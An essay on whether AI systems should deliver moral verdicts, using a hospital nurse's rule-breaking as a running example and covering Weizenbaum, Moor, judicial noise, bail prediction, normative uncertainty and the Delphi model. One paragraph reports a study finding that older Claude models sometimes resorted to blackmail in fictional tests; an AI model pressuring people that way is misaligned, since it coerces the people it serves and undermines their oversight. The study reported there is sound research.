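# AI as a Judge of Human Moral Conduct, and the Replacement of Human Judgement

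## What soft decisions are and why people ask whether machines should make them

A moral verdict is a judgement about whether a person acted wrongly, how much blame they bear, or what response they deserve. Parents, juries, employers and friends reach such verdicts every day. People now put the same questions to AI systems, especially chatbots that run on large language models. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, then trained further to follow instructions. Someone describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was in the wrong. A manager pastes in a complaint and asks what sanction would be fair. An AI system serves as a machine judge when a person or an institution uses its output as a moral verdict on somebody, either as advice or as the decision itself.

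People worried about machines making decisions long before chatbots. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), opens with a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation. The slide's argument is, in effect, that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can ever hold it accountable. The essay also grants that automation can be useful for tedious, routine decisions with clear and consistent criteria, which suggests that the kind of decision matters at least as much as the kind of machine.

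A soft decision applies a contested or open-ended standard, such as "fair", "reasonable" or "blameworthy", so no later measurement can show whether it was right. A hard decision is one that someone can check against a fact, a measured outcome or a clear rule, such as whether a payment arrived before the deadline or whether it will rain tomorrow. "Hard" does not mean difficult here. Blaming a driver who hits a cyclist while texting is a soft decision, even though almost everyone would make it. Diagnosing a rare disease is a hard decision because someone can check the diagnosis against the facts, even if most doctors would get it wrong.

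"Soft decision" is not a settled technical term. Moor (1979) described something close to this idea in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, where he separated decisions under "clear standards" from decisions under "fuzzy standards". Betting on a horse falls under clear standards because the horse either wins or doesn't, and after enough races the bettor has a record of wins and losses. A professor's grading is fuzzier because nobody can count the correct and incorrect grades. The think tank New America uses another label in *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* for cases such as how a self-driving car should position itself between a large truck and a small car.

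Lawyers have an older distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, settles in advance what counts as a breach, while a standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves that to whoever judges the case afterwards. Applying a rule is usually a hard decision and applying a standard is usually a soft one, but there are exceptions because rules can contain vague words. Even when a rule is precise, someone has to decide whether to enforce it against a particular person on a particular occasion, and that is often the softest decision in the process.

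### A nurse, a daughter and a visiting rule

Suppose a hospital ward closes to visitors at 8 p.m. A woman whose father is dying arrives shortly before midnight, and the nurse on duty breaks the rule and lets her in. The father dies before morning. The hospital must then decide whether to discipline the nurse.

Part of this decision is hard, meaning that it consists of questions of fact. The door log shows when the daughter came in. The written policy shows which rule applied, whether it has an exception for dying patients and who may grant one. Whether the nurse knew the policy may be difficult to establish, but it is also a question of fact, and her training record is relevant evidence.

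The remaining questions are soft, and the panel could agree on every fact and still disagree about them. The first is whether the nurse was wrong to let the daughter in. One member of the panel thinks she wasn't, because the rule exists for the good of patients and following it that night would have done nobody any good. Another thinks she was, because a colleague turned a different family away the week before, and a ward where each nurse makes her own exceptions treats families unequally. If she was wrong, the panel must decide how much blame she bears, given that she had only a few minutes to decide and nobody senior to ask. It must also decide whether the hospital should do nothing, have a quiet word with her, put a note on her file or give her a formal warning. If the hospital warns her, the outcome won't show whether the warning was right, whether she resigns a month later or serves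 faithfully for ten more years.

The nurse also has a stake in who decides, which the distinction philosophers draw between reliance and trust helps explain. Relying on a judge requires only that the judge have a good record, as with a thermometer. Trusting a judge also means expecting the judge to answer to the person judged by hearing her objections, giving her reasons, and owning any mistake. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, draws a similar distinction. It argues that someone harmed by a moral agent can complain of being wronged, but someone harmed by a computer cannot, because a computer is not a moral agent. This objection does not depend on computers making morally worse decisions. The nurse can also want more than a good record from whoever puts a warning on her file without settling the separate dispute over whether machines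 can understand moral reasons.

Even reliance is awkward with soft decisions, because it depends on the judge having a good record. Counting the judge's right answers requires ground truth, an independently known answer to score each decision against. The door log records the time of the visit, but nothing in the hospital provides ground truth about blame.

### Weizenbaum's refusal and McCarthy's question

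The argument over machine judges took shape in 1976 around *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. A decade earlier he had written ELIZA, a conversation program whose best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the patient's sentences into questions. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. It also recounts that a group of psychiatrists proposed that such a system could handle several hundred patients an hour, and that Weizenbaum was appalled and wrote his book in reaction.

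In the book, Weizenbaum takes up a question he attributes to John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory: what does a judge know that we cannot tell a computer? He called asking it a "monstrous obscenity". Computers might reach correct decisions in some cases, he wrote, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", so people ought not to give them such tasks. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, traces part of this argument to Hannah Arendt, from whom he took the contrast between officials who judge and officials who merely calculate. It also quotes his 1972 warning that once no human is responsible for the machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it.

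*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) reduces the book's argument to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong for us to make people count as less than "whole persons". The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

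Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted that the first premise is as simple as it sounds, because voting rightly treats people as anonymous units. A panel that read the nurse's file with her name blacked out, to guard against favouritism, would be doing something similar. He added that the argument, taken to its limit, implies that the worst human decision maker is better than the best program. He also objected to Weizenbaum's advice to obey one's inner voice, because nobody else can hear it. That objection applies well beyond computer science, since a panel chair who "just knows" that the nurse deserves a warning gives her no more to argue with than an opaque program does.

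McCarthy (1976) was harsher. His draft review of March 1976 complained that the book made extreme statements and then contradicted them, and counted it among attacks on the scientific view of the world. A month later, Weizenbaum (1976) protested in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he had set no limit on machine reasoning and saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He argued instead that a computer gets its knowledge of the world through a different life from ours, so its intelligence must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. He also had an objection that would apply however intelligent the machine was. Prefrontal lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, he wrote, and what matters is what else the treatment does to the patient. He thought a patient whose therapist is a computer would learn to see himself as an object.

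McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered within two days. He argued that different experience does not prevent understanding, because people who can neither see nor hear develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This example supports his argument less than it seems to, because such people still have bodies and families, know that they will die, and can receive blame and forgiveness from others. It shows that understanding can survive the loss of some senses, but not that it can survive the absence of a human life. McCarthy's argument about lobotomy was better: if the operation destroys essential parts of the personality, it is not a cure. He also conceded that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature and that he had no candidate program to defend. Ten years later, McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, still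 placed no limit on how well a program might eventually understand humans, though he called this "just an opinion" and did not think the problem was ready to be tackled.

Weizenbaum remarked at the end of his response that it was no wonder he and McCarthy talked past one another, and he was right. McCarthy was defending a claim about what computers could come to understand, while Weizenbaum was mainly arguing about which decisions people should hand over to them, and had already granted that the computer might get the answer right. But Weizenbaum's argument also has a gap. He wrote that the bases of a computer's decisions would be unacceptable "always and necessarily" because of its different upbringing, yet how a judge came to know something doesn't determine whether the judge's reasons are good. McCarthy's claim has become much easier to test, since current models will discuss a nurse's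 conduct at any length and experimenters compare the models' verdicts with those of human judges.

### What a lawyer would hand over

D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, took the question about judges literally and asked what a society would gain and lose by replacing them with computers. He made two large assumptions. The first is that legal theorists have made the law completely determinate, so that even the hardest case has an answer in existing law. The second is that the computer always gives the same answer to the same facts.

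An operator types the facts of a dispute into a program. The program compares them with the facts of earlier cases using multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of many factors contributes to an outcome, and returns a score. A positive score means the plaintiff wins, and a negative score means the defendant wins. A score close to 1 means the law almost entirely favors the plaintiff, and a score close to 0 means the precedents are divided. A higher court could make a policy of reviewing every case that scores between −0.05 and 0.05.

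He wanted to begin with procedure, jurisdiction and the choice of which state's law governs a case, where little was at stake. He thought the ordinary person would say that cheap and prompt decisions are better than right ones in these areas, but he held the opposite for someone on trial for their life. The drawbacks he listed included a freezing of the law, because new decisions would only reflect old ones, and a sense of dehumanisation if computers began to rule on the merits. He allowed that Weizenbaum might be right that a machine without empathy would produce bizarre results. The benefits he listed were savings of time and money, and impartiality, and he asked whether human judgement is "just a euphemism for arbitrariness, discretion, or bias".

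His sharpest complaint against Weizenbaum was that most people who need a psychotherapist cannot afford one, so without the computer they would get no help. He recognized that this argument does not apply as well to courts, because the parties do not pay the judge.

The scheme's weakness is that it leaves soft decisions to people. It stipulates that law is determinate, which makes every legal question hard, but whether somebody behaved "reasonably" or "negligently" mixes law with fact. D'Amato was content to let a jury answer that question and have the operator type in the result. In the hospital case, the operator would enter "the nurse acted unreasonably", which is most of what the panel had to decide. The program could also be biased, even though D'Amato wrote that a computer has no bias unless someone programs it in, because a regression on past judgments fits whatever influenced past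 judges. He recognized the danger, warning that the program might find a link between winning and the number of letters in a party's name. If earlier panels treated junior nurses more harshly, the program would consistently do the same.

He also thought criminal cases were the worst place to start, partly because juries sometimes acquit people who are guilty under the law. A computer that must follow the law could never provide that safeguard. The nurse's best hope may similarly be a panel that finds she broke the rule but declines to punish her.

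### Competence, and who chooses the values

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought both camps had made up their minds too early. He separated the power to make decisions, which comes with a position, from the ability to make them. Many people may be able to make the decisions that only a president has the power to make. Whether a computer has the ability is an empirical question, and in 1979 nobody knew the answer for most kinds of decision.

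A machine's record can show whether it decides well when the standards are clear, but when they are fuzzy the record provides less evidence and the machine's justifications matter more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics using more than 200 rules and could explain how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. That figure measures the experts' approval, which can be checked in medicine because the laboratory eventually identifies the bacterium. A committee that approved three quarters of a machine's verdicts on nurses could check them only against its own members' judgement.

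Still, the approach gave him an answer to Weizenbaum. He argued that the claim that computers are outsiders to human affairs confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence, since a visiting doctor may treat the sick better than anyone who grew up among them. A computer might conceivably justify its judicial decisions with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. Perhaps no computer ever will, but that would not be a necessary truth.

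Moor did not think competence alone settled whether a computer should make a decision. He considered and rejected three prohibitions, which would have barred computers from decisions that humans want to make, decisions that humans make more competently, and decisions that humans cannot override. Against the third, he imagined computer-driven cars that cause far fewer deaths, with the accident rate soaring whenever a human takes over. He did accept that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because people judge everything else by these norms, including the computers. He expected this ban to sacrifice little, since people rarely change their basic values. Because people cannot sue a computer, they remain responsible for asking how it has shown its competence and why it should decide in a given case instead of a person.

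Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology at the University of Virginia, argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that people cannot reserve values for themselves as Moor proposed, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Review of "Algorithmic bias"* explains the view of another philosopher, Gabbrielle Johnson, that developers make value judgements whenever they decide an algorithm's goal, its criteria for success, what counts as a mistake and which data matter. If the hospital commissioned a program to recommend sanctions, the developers could reward it for agreeing with past panels, for reducing complaints from families, or for keeping experienced nurses in their jobs. Each goal ranks some values above others, and the nurse might fare differently under each.

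People chose the design in all of these versions, which keeps the developers answerable for it, and a defender of Moor could reply that people therefore did the choosing. But Moor's ban also covers priorities among values, and the nurse's case is almost entirely about priorities. Everybody at the hospital already cares about the dying and about treating families alike. They need someone to say which comes first on this night, on this ward, and general aims such as happiness and the relief of suffering do not settle this. A machine that answers has set a priority, if only for one nurse. Moor's seemingly narrow exception therefore covers a very wide range of soft decisions.

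The dispute raises questions of reliability, legitimacy and loss for the hospital. Reliability is how consistently a judge reaches verdicts that are correct, or at least well supported. Evidence bears on it, as Moor insisted, and better models could remove many of the doubts. Legitimacy is the right to decide and to expect others to accept the decision. A correct answer alone does not give a judge that right, so a stranger who read the file and reached the correct verdict would still have no authority to put a warning on the nurse's record. Loss concerns what disappears when people stop judging. Weizenbaum feared for the patient's picture of himself, and D'Amato feared that the law would stop developing. On the ward, senior nurses might never again have to work out together what the visiting rule is for.

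## The case for letting machines judge

The case for machine judges starts from the failings of human ones. Its defenders don't have to show that a machine understands what a nurse owes a dying man. They can put the argument in four lines:

1. Human judges are inconsistent and biased.
2. A machine can be more consistent than they are, and cheaper and quicker too.
3. People have a right to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it.
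4. So the machine should decide.

Cox (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, calls this the Better Decision Argument in *Hardwiring Hercules?* and associates it mainly with two other legal scholars, Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese. They turn each reason for wanting a human judge into a requirement that a machine might meet. They respond to concerns about bias by saying that humans are biased too, and that engineers should fix the machine. They also argue that a human official can violate a claimant's dignity just as easily, by treating the claimant as a number. Machine judging still involves human judgement, in their view, because people choose the machine's goals and test it before they release it. On this view, the only limits on machine judges are technical.

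Huq did not extend his argument to moral verdicts. Writing in 2020, he made an exception for decisions with "normative shades", partly because no machine of the time could handle them. Applying his argument to the nurse therefore takes it further than he did. Cox thinks language models have undermined the exception, since they can now at least imitate moral reasoning.

In 1991 Jaap van den Herik, a professor of legal informatics at Leiden, proposed that a computer should become the judge after three months of impeccable advice, whatever anybody thought about it. Schmidt (2007), in *Ought Computers Adjudicate?*, granted for the sake of argument that computers could do the job, but doubted that they would simply take it over, noting that people still hold chess tournaments for people even though computers play at a very high level. Van den Herik's proposal also assumes that somebody can recognise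 impeccable advice, which is much harder in a disciplinary hearing than in chess.

### How much human judges vary

Critics of human judges object to both bias and noise. Bias pushes decisions in one direction, for instance against one group of defendants. Noise is unwanted variation in how similar cases are decided, either between judges or by one judge over time. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan find both bias and noise in American criminal justice, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day.

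Advocates of machine judgement take the term "noise" from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Noise* (2021) draws on a 1981 study of 208 US federal judges. Each judge proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. All the judges favoured prison in only three cases. In one case, the average prison term was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years. Differences in the evidence can't explain the spread, since everyone read the same descriptions, though judges may be less careful with hypothetical cases than with real defendants.

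Real asylum cases show a similar spread. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the rates at which US immigration judges granted asylum to people from the same country. In the Miami court, one judge granted 5 per cent of Colombian claims and another 88 per cent. Differences between the individual claims are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

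Bias is harder to measure, because defendants from different groups may also differ in ways that ought to matter. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017) addresses this by using the fact that some defendants are assigned by chance to lenient judges and others to strict ones, which lets researchers compare defendants who only just obtained release. This method showed bias against black defendants, whereas a simple comparison on the same data suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants. Anyone who checks a court or a machine with the simple comparison could therefore miss the bias.

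Some variation between judges comes from their outlook. According to *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, Ash and Chen examined the earlier opinions of 26 appeal judges who later reached the Supreme Court. The judge whose choice of precedents was most typical of Republicans was 32 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote than the judge whose choice was most typical of Democrats. Whether this difference is noise or reasonable disagreement is disputable, and the answer depends on whether one believes that the law has one correct reading or that judges can reasonably weigh liberty and order differently.

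The best-known evidence against human judges is weak. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour started each session at about 65 per cent, fell almost to zero, and returned to about 65 per cent after the judges had stopped to eat. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied within months that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who won far less often, usually went last. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner offered a simpler explanation. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce much of the drop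 even if they were neither hungry nor unfair.

The study has kept its reputation despite these criticisms. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarises Zoe McCallum's argument that an AI judge knows the whole law, is less biased than people, and gives rulings that don't vary with the time of day. Downes, a writer on education and technology, suspects that something is missing, because human judges sense countless details about why people act, even when they can't name them. That may be true, but when a judge senses something about a Colombian applicant and can't name it, it could as easily be the judge's own prejudice. The sentencing and asylum figures make a strong case against human judges even without the parole findings.

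### Bail in New York

Judges vary, but that alone does not show that a machine would do better. The best evidence that it can is in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The researchers trained a program on several hundred thousand such cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to turn up in court. The program used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

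Jailed defendants have no chance to miss a court date, so nobody knows whether they would have missed one if released. The researchers therefore could not count the judges' mistakes directly. They worked around this problem in two ways.

One comparison used the fact that lenient and strict judges in the city see similar defendants. The researchers began with the people whom the most lenient judges had released. Their later behaviour was on record, so the researchers didn't have to guess how anyone would have behaved. They let the program choose which of these people to jail, riskiest first, until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. The program prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges did, with the same number of people in jail.

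For the citywide estimate, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. They then tested how far the gains shrank if the jailed defendants were really riskier than their records suggested. On the main assumption, a policy that followed the program could have jailed 41.9 per cent fewer people with no rise in crime, or jailed as many people as before and cut crime by 24.7 per cent. The word "crime" is misleading here, because in these estimates it means failure to appear in court. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government summary of the 2017 working paper, makes this clearer and also reports an 11.1 per cent fall in other crimes with the jail population held constant.

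The judges erred in clear cases as well as close ones. They released almost half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

Not every program does so well. US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on more than 130 undisclosed variables, in over a million cases. According to *Psychological AI*, its predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The difference in quality between the two programs became clear only when they were tested against real outcomes.

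Such a test was possible in New York because state law required judges to consider only the risk of flight when deciding bail. Their decisions could be judged almost entirely by whether defendants came to court, since a judge who jailed somebody for any other reason was going beyond the law. In a state where judges also weigh danger to the public, a program that predicted only missed court dates could look better than the judges merely because its task was easier.

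Even in New York, someone still had to make a value judgment. The city could use the program to jail fewer people, to reduce missed court dates, or to do some of each, but no prediction shows how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify taking away a year of somebody's freedom.

### From missed court dates to blame

The argument treats a more consistent decision as a better one. In hard decisions there is a good reason for this. Statisticians often measure error by squaring each miss and taking the average, and this total splits neatly into two parts:

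mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose five judges sentence the same offender to 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 years, and the right sentence is 4. Their average is 7, so their bias is 3 years, which contributes 9 to the mean squared error. The spread around the average contributes another 8, for a total of 17. A machine that always imposed 7 years would remove the spread and reduce the error to 9. One that always imposed 12 years would be just as consistent but have an error of 64.

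The example depends on knowing that the right sentence is 4 years. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein stress that one can measure noise without knowing the right answer, just as the back of a target shows how scattered the shots are but not where the bullseye is. This helps defenders of machines, because they can prove that human judgements are scattered even when no one can verify the right decision. If two hospital panels would treat the same nurse differently, at least one of them is open to criticism. But measuring scatter doesn't show whether the machine's consistent verdicts are close to right.

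Some decisions may have no single right answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when values conflict, one option may be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good. She calls such options "on a par" and the choice between them a hard choice, which this report calls a soft decision. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) uses her idea to argue against delegating such choices to machines. Its example is someone torn between working as a musician, which would bring artistic pleasure, and as an accountant, which would bring financial security.

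The same test applies to the nurse's case. Suppose the panel is torn between a quiet word, which respects what she did for the dying man and his daughter, and a formal warning, which respects the family that her colleague turned away. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one should make it the better choice. Letting the nurse bring a colleague would make the quiet word slightly kinder, and so better than it was, but a panel that was torn before would probably still be torn. So the original options were not equally good, and by assumption neither was better.

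Chang's critics say instead that one option really is better and the panel can't tell which. A small improvement wouldn't end that kind of doubt either, so the test alone can't rule out their explanation. The difference matters for machines because a better model might find a right answer that is hard to find, but if the options are on a par, there is no better decision to find.

Schmidt had run into the same problem with a formula. He proposed that a judiciary is justified only as long as the value it returns to the community, minus the value the community puts in, is at least zero. He acknowledged that these values might not be measurable in money, and he listed their incommensurability, or lack of a common scale, among the possible objections to computer judges. Without a common scale, no one can do the subtraction, though human judges also lack one and still decide cases.

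Chang argues that people at that point commit themselves. Someone who chooses music becomes a person who puts art before security, and this commitment gives them a reason they did not have before. Kozlovski concludes that people who delegate such choices give up the power to shape who they are. This is convincing for careers and marriages, but less so for verdicts on others, since the panel members are deciding about the nurse's life, not their own. Kozlovski extends the idea to companies and societies, and a hospital might commit itself to putting mercy before the visiting rule. But a machine could then apply that commitment to the next nurse, probably more consistently than a series of tired panels. Chang's argument is therefore a much stronger reason for people to make the commitment themselves than for them to decide each later case.

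### Cox on explanations and uncertainty

Cox instead assumes that there may well be something a judge ought to do, but that the judge often doesn't know what it is, even with all the facts. Cox calls this normative uncertainty and uses it against both sides of the debate.

Defenders of human judges often argue that a machine can't properly explain its decisions. According to Cox, they want an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. Modern machine learning makes this difficult because a program's workings may be too complex for anyone to follow, or may rest on patterns that nobody can connect to a sensible reason.

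Cox replies that a conscientious human judge often can't provide an aligned explanation either. In an invented case, a bystander named Turner sees a driverless car heading for a crowded junction. She hacks into it and swerves it away, and it hits a cyclist, Primo, who sues. The judge gives even odds to two legal theories. On one, saving the crowd is a complete defence. On the other, it is no defence if the person who acted used somebody's body as a mere means. Under either theory, the right answer is obvious. With no reason to favour one theory over the other, the judge can rationally decide by flipping a coin but can't rationally say so in the written opinion, because an opinion that treated the case as a toss-up would be wrong under both theories. The judge therefore publishes confident reasons that did not decide the case. Cox argues that the same thing happens when the odds are uneven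 or the tie-breaker is more respectable than a coin.

The example is contrived. Cox acknowledges that real judges do sometimes write that a case is close, but insists that doing so has a drawback. Still, the argument weakens one common defence of human judges, because it doesn't depend on judges being lazy or prejudiced. It does not settle whether judges owe people reasons on other grounds, which is a question about their authority.

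The same uncertainty then counts against the machine. Cox argues that telling people they have a right to the better decision is little comfort when nobody is sure what "better" means. Engineers usually respond by picking the most plausible standard and building it into the machine. Cox identifies two mistakes in this approach.

One problem with following only the most plausible moral view is that the machine may pass over an option that every view permits. Suppose the more plausible view permits either speaking to a nurse privately or putting a note on the nurse's file, while the less plausible view permits only the private conversation. The machine might choose the note, even though both views permit the conversation.

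The other mistake is to ignore how bad each error would be. Suppose the hospital is 90 per cent confident that equal treatment of families should come first, in which case letting the nurse off would be a minor lapse. It gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that punishing mercy to the dying is a grave wrong, twenty times as bad. The numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning goes:

| | Equal treatment comes first (90%) | Mercy comes first (10%) | Expected cost |
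|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the nurse | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Don't warn her | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

A machine with the favoured view built in would warn her every time, but a judge who took the uncertainty seriously would not, even while thinking that view was probably correct.

A defender of machines has two good replies. First, human judges also just pick, and a panel chair with a pet theory about discipline is no more likely than a program to draw up this table. Second, engineers could build a machine that hedges. Cox welcomes work by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig on machines that treat their own objectives as uncertain, act cautiously and ask people questions. Cox also suggests that judges could use language models to find flaws in their own reasoning. The objection is therefore strongest against a program with one fixed goal, and better design could remove part of it.

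Design can't determine the numbers, though, so someone has to decide that mercy deserves 10 per cent and that one wrong is twenty times as bad as another. The two moral views may also share no scale on which "twenty times" means anything. Cox admits that nobody has a general solution to this, for machines or for people.

Cox instead asks how much to settle at once. Drivers learn not to swerve for squirrels, and it makes sense to fix that rule in advance because there is no time to think on the road. A car that follows it may handle a kangaroo badly, but kangaroos are rare in most places and the rule may still save lives overall. Courts are different because part of their job is to handle unusual cases. A hospital that installs a machine judge decides every future visiting case on the day it chooses the settings, whereas a panel decides about one nurse and can reconsider when the next nurse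 does something nobody foresaw. Cox doesn't claim that deciding case by case is always right, and a hospital that rethinks its values at every hearing will produce the same noise that started the argument.

### People who are still waiting

Defenders of machine judges can accept much of this and still object that it compares the machine with a hearing many people never get. King's College London's *Judged by the Machines?* (2023) points out that victims, witnesses and accused people can wait years for a decision. Others can't afford to bring a claim. D'Amato made the same point about patients who couldn't pay for a psychotherapist, and it remains part of the case for legal AI. Tews (2026) discusses with Benjamin Alarie, in *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*, how the technology could make the legal system more accessible.

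In *Robophobia*, Woods (2022) argues that bias against nonhuman deciders harms people. His example is self-driving cars, where the charge of bias is easy to support because crashes by human and machine drivers can be counted. The charge is harder to support for moral verdicts. A nurse who would rather face a human panel may lose nothing measurable, so it isn't clear that her preference is a mistake.

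Delay does obvious harm. If the hospital suspends the nurse for eight months until the panel can meet, the wait has already harmed her more than most of the penalties the panel might impose. A machine could give her an answer the same afternoon. Cox grants that speed can sometimes serve a person's dignity and autonomy, even if the decision is somewhat less accurate. The nurse might reasonably accept the machine's answer, particularly if she could still ask for a hearing afterwards.

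How strongly this supports a machine judge depends on the cause of the delay. Much of the work in a case is establishing the facts, which has to happen before anyone can judge. A machine could read the door log, find the visiting policy and set out the undisputed facts within minutes. If the panel had been waiting for those facts, the nurse would get her hearing months earlier, and people would still decide whether to warn her.

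## How an AI system reaches a moral verdict

Suppose the hospital asks a model for the verdict as well as the facts. The ward manager types half a page about the night the daughter came and adds, "Was the nurse wrong, and what should we do?" Within seconds, the model produces an answer with reasons. In doing so, it leaves out some things that matter to the case and brings in others from outside the manager's account.

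### What the manager types

The model usually has only the half page to go on. The page may include the hour, the rule and the father's condition but omit the family that a colleague turned away the week before, perhaps because the manager never heard about them. A panel could call in the colleague, or ask the nurse what she knew and whom she tried to reach. A chatbot can ask the manager for more information, or give a verdict that depends on the missing facts. The hospital could also connect it to the door log and the policy files, but those won't include the nurse's own explanation unless somebody has already interviewed her.

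A model can also add facts. Even if the account doesn't mention the other patients, the model may produce a fluent answer that factors in their disturbed sleep, as though the account had reported a complaint.

The model then builds its answer one fragment of a word at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "The nurse was" it assigns "right" a probability of 55 per cent and "wrong" 45 per cent. These figures describe how likely each continuation is, given the model's training, not how likely it is that she acted wrongly. The selection usually involves some chance, so a second run on the same half page could produce the opposite verdict.

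The probabilities come first from the text on which the developer trained the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines why older versions sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. Its explanation is that later training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. The model behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. There are also many stories about kind nurses and heartless rules, and a model might follow their plot where its later training offers no guidance.

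### Delphi

The clearest record of an attempt to train moral judgement directly into a machine comes from Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues gathered 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and converted them into pairs of a situation and an answer, such as "helping a friend" and "it's good" (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They then trained a language model that already had some training in common-sense questions to predict the answer from the situation.

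Delphi handled small changes of context well. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations it had not seen in training, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model of the period.

Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) points out that "accuracy" in these figures means reproducing what people think, not being right. Moral sense may also explain less of the gap between the two models than it appears to. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent once its prompt included some worked examples, ahead of the much stronger GPT-4 without examples, at 79.5 per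 cent. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the data. Much of what Delphi learned in training was probably how these particular crowdworkers phrase and grade things.

The public soon found flaws in Delphi's judgements. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it okay to spend 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend 15 billion, and visitors easily got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards required users to accept conditions. Nautilus found that Delphi approved of telling a Christian that God does not exist but not of telling a Muslim the same.

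The failures closest to the nurse's case concern rule-breaking. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled with potentially unlawful acts. Its developers think that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but that an emergency might, and that having hungry children might excuse a theft. Delphi took only a phrase or a sentence as input. To put the nurse's case to it, the manager would have had to reduce the night's events to something like "letting a visitor in after hours to see her dying father", and so decide in advance which details mattered.

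Critics also doubted that the training data consisted of moral judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) notes that Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which mixes medical advice and religious rules with morality. The journal version of the Delphi paper defends a broad approach by citing recent moral psychology, which finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That defence may cover the coffee example, but avoiding an allergen is neither a moral norm nor a social convention.

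In the journal version, Jiang and her colleagues are more open about whose morality Delphi had learned. The crowdworkers were mostly educated, white and American, and Delphi rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. The researchers also tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that assigned a human right to a group of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, most often those about poor and homeless people. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi had apparently treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, in which poor people often don't have those rights in practice. A manager who asks whether nurses "can" bend the visiting rule may similarly get an answer about what usually happens.

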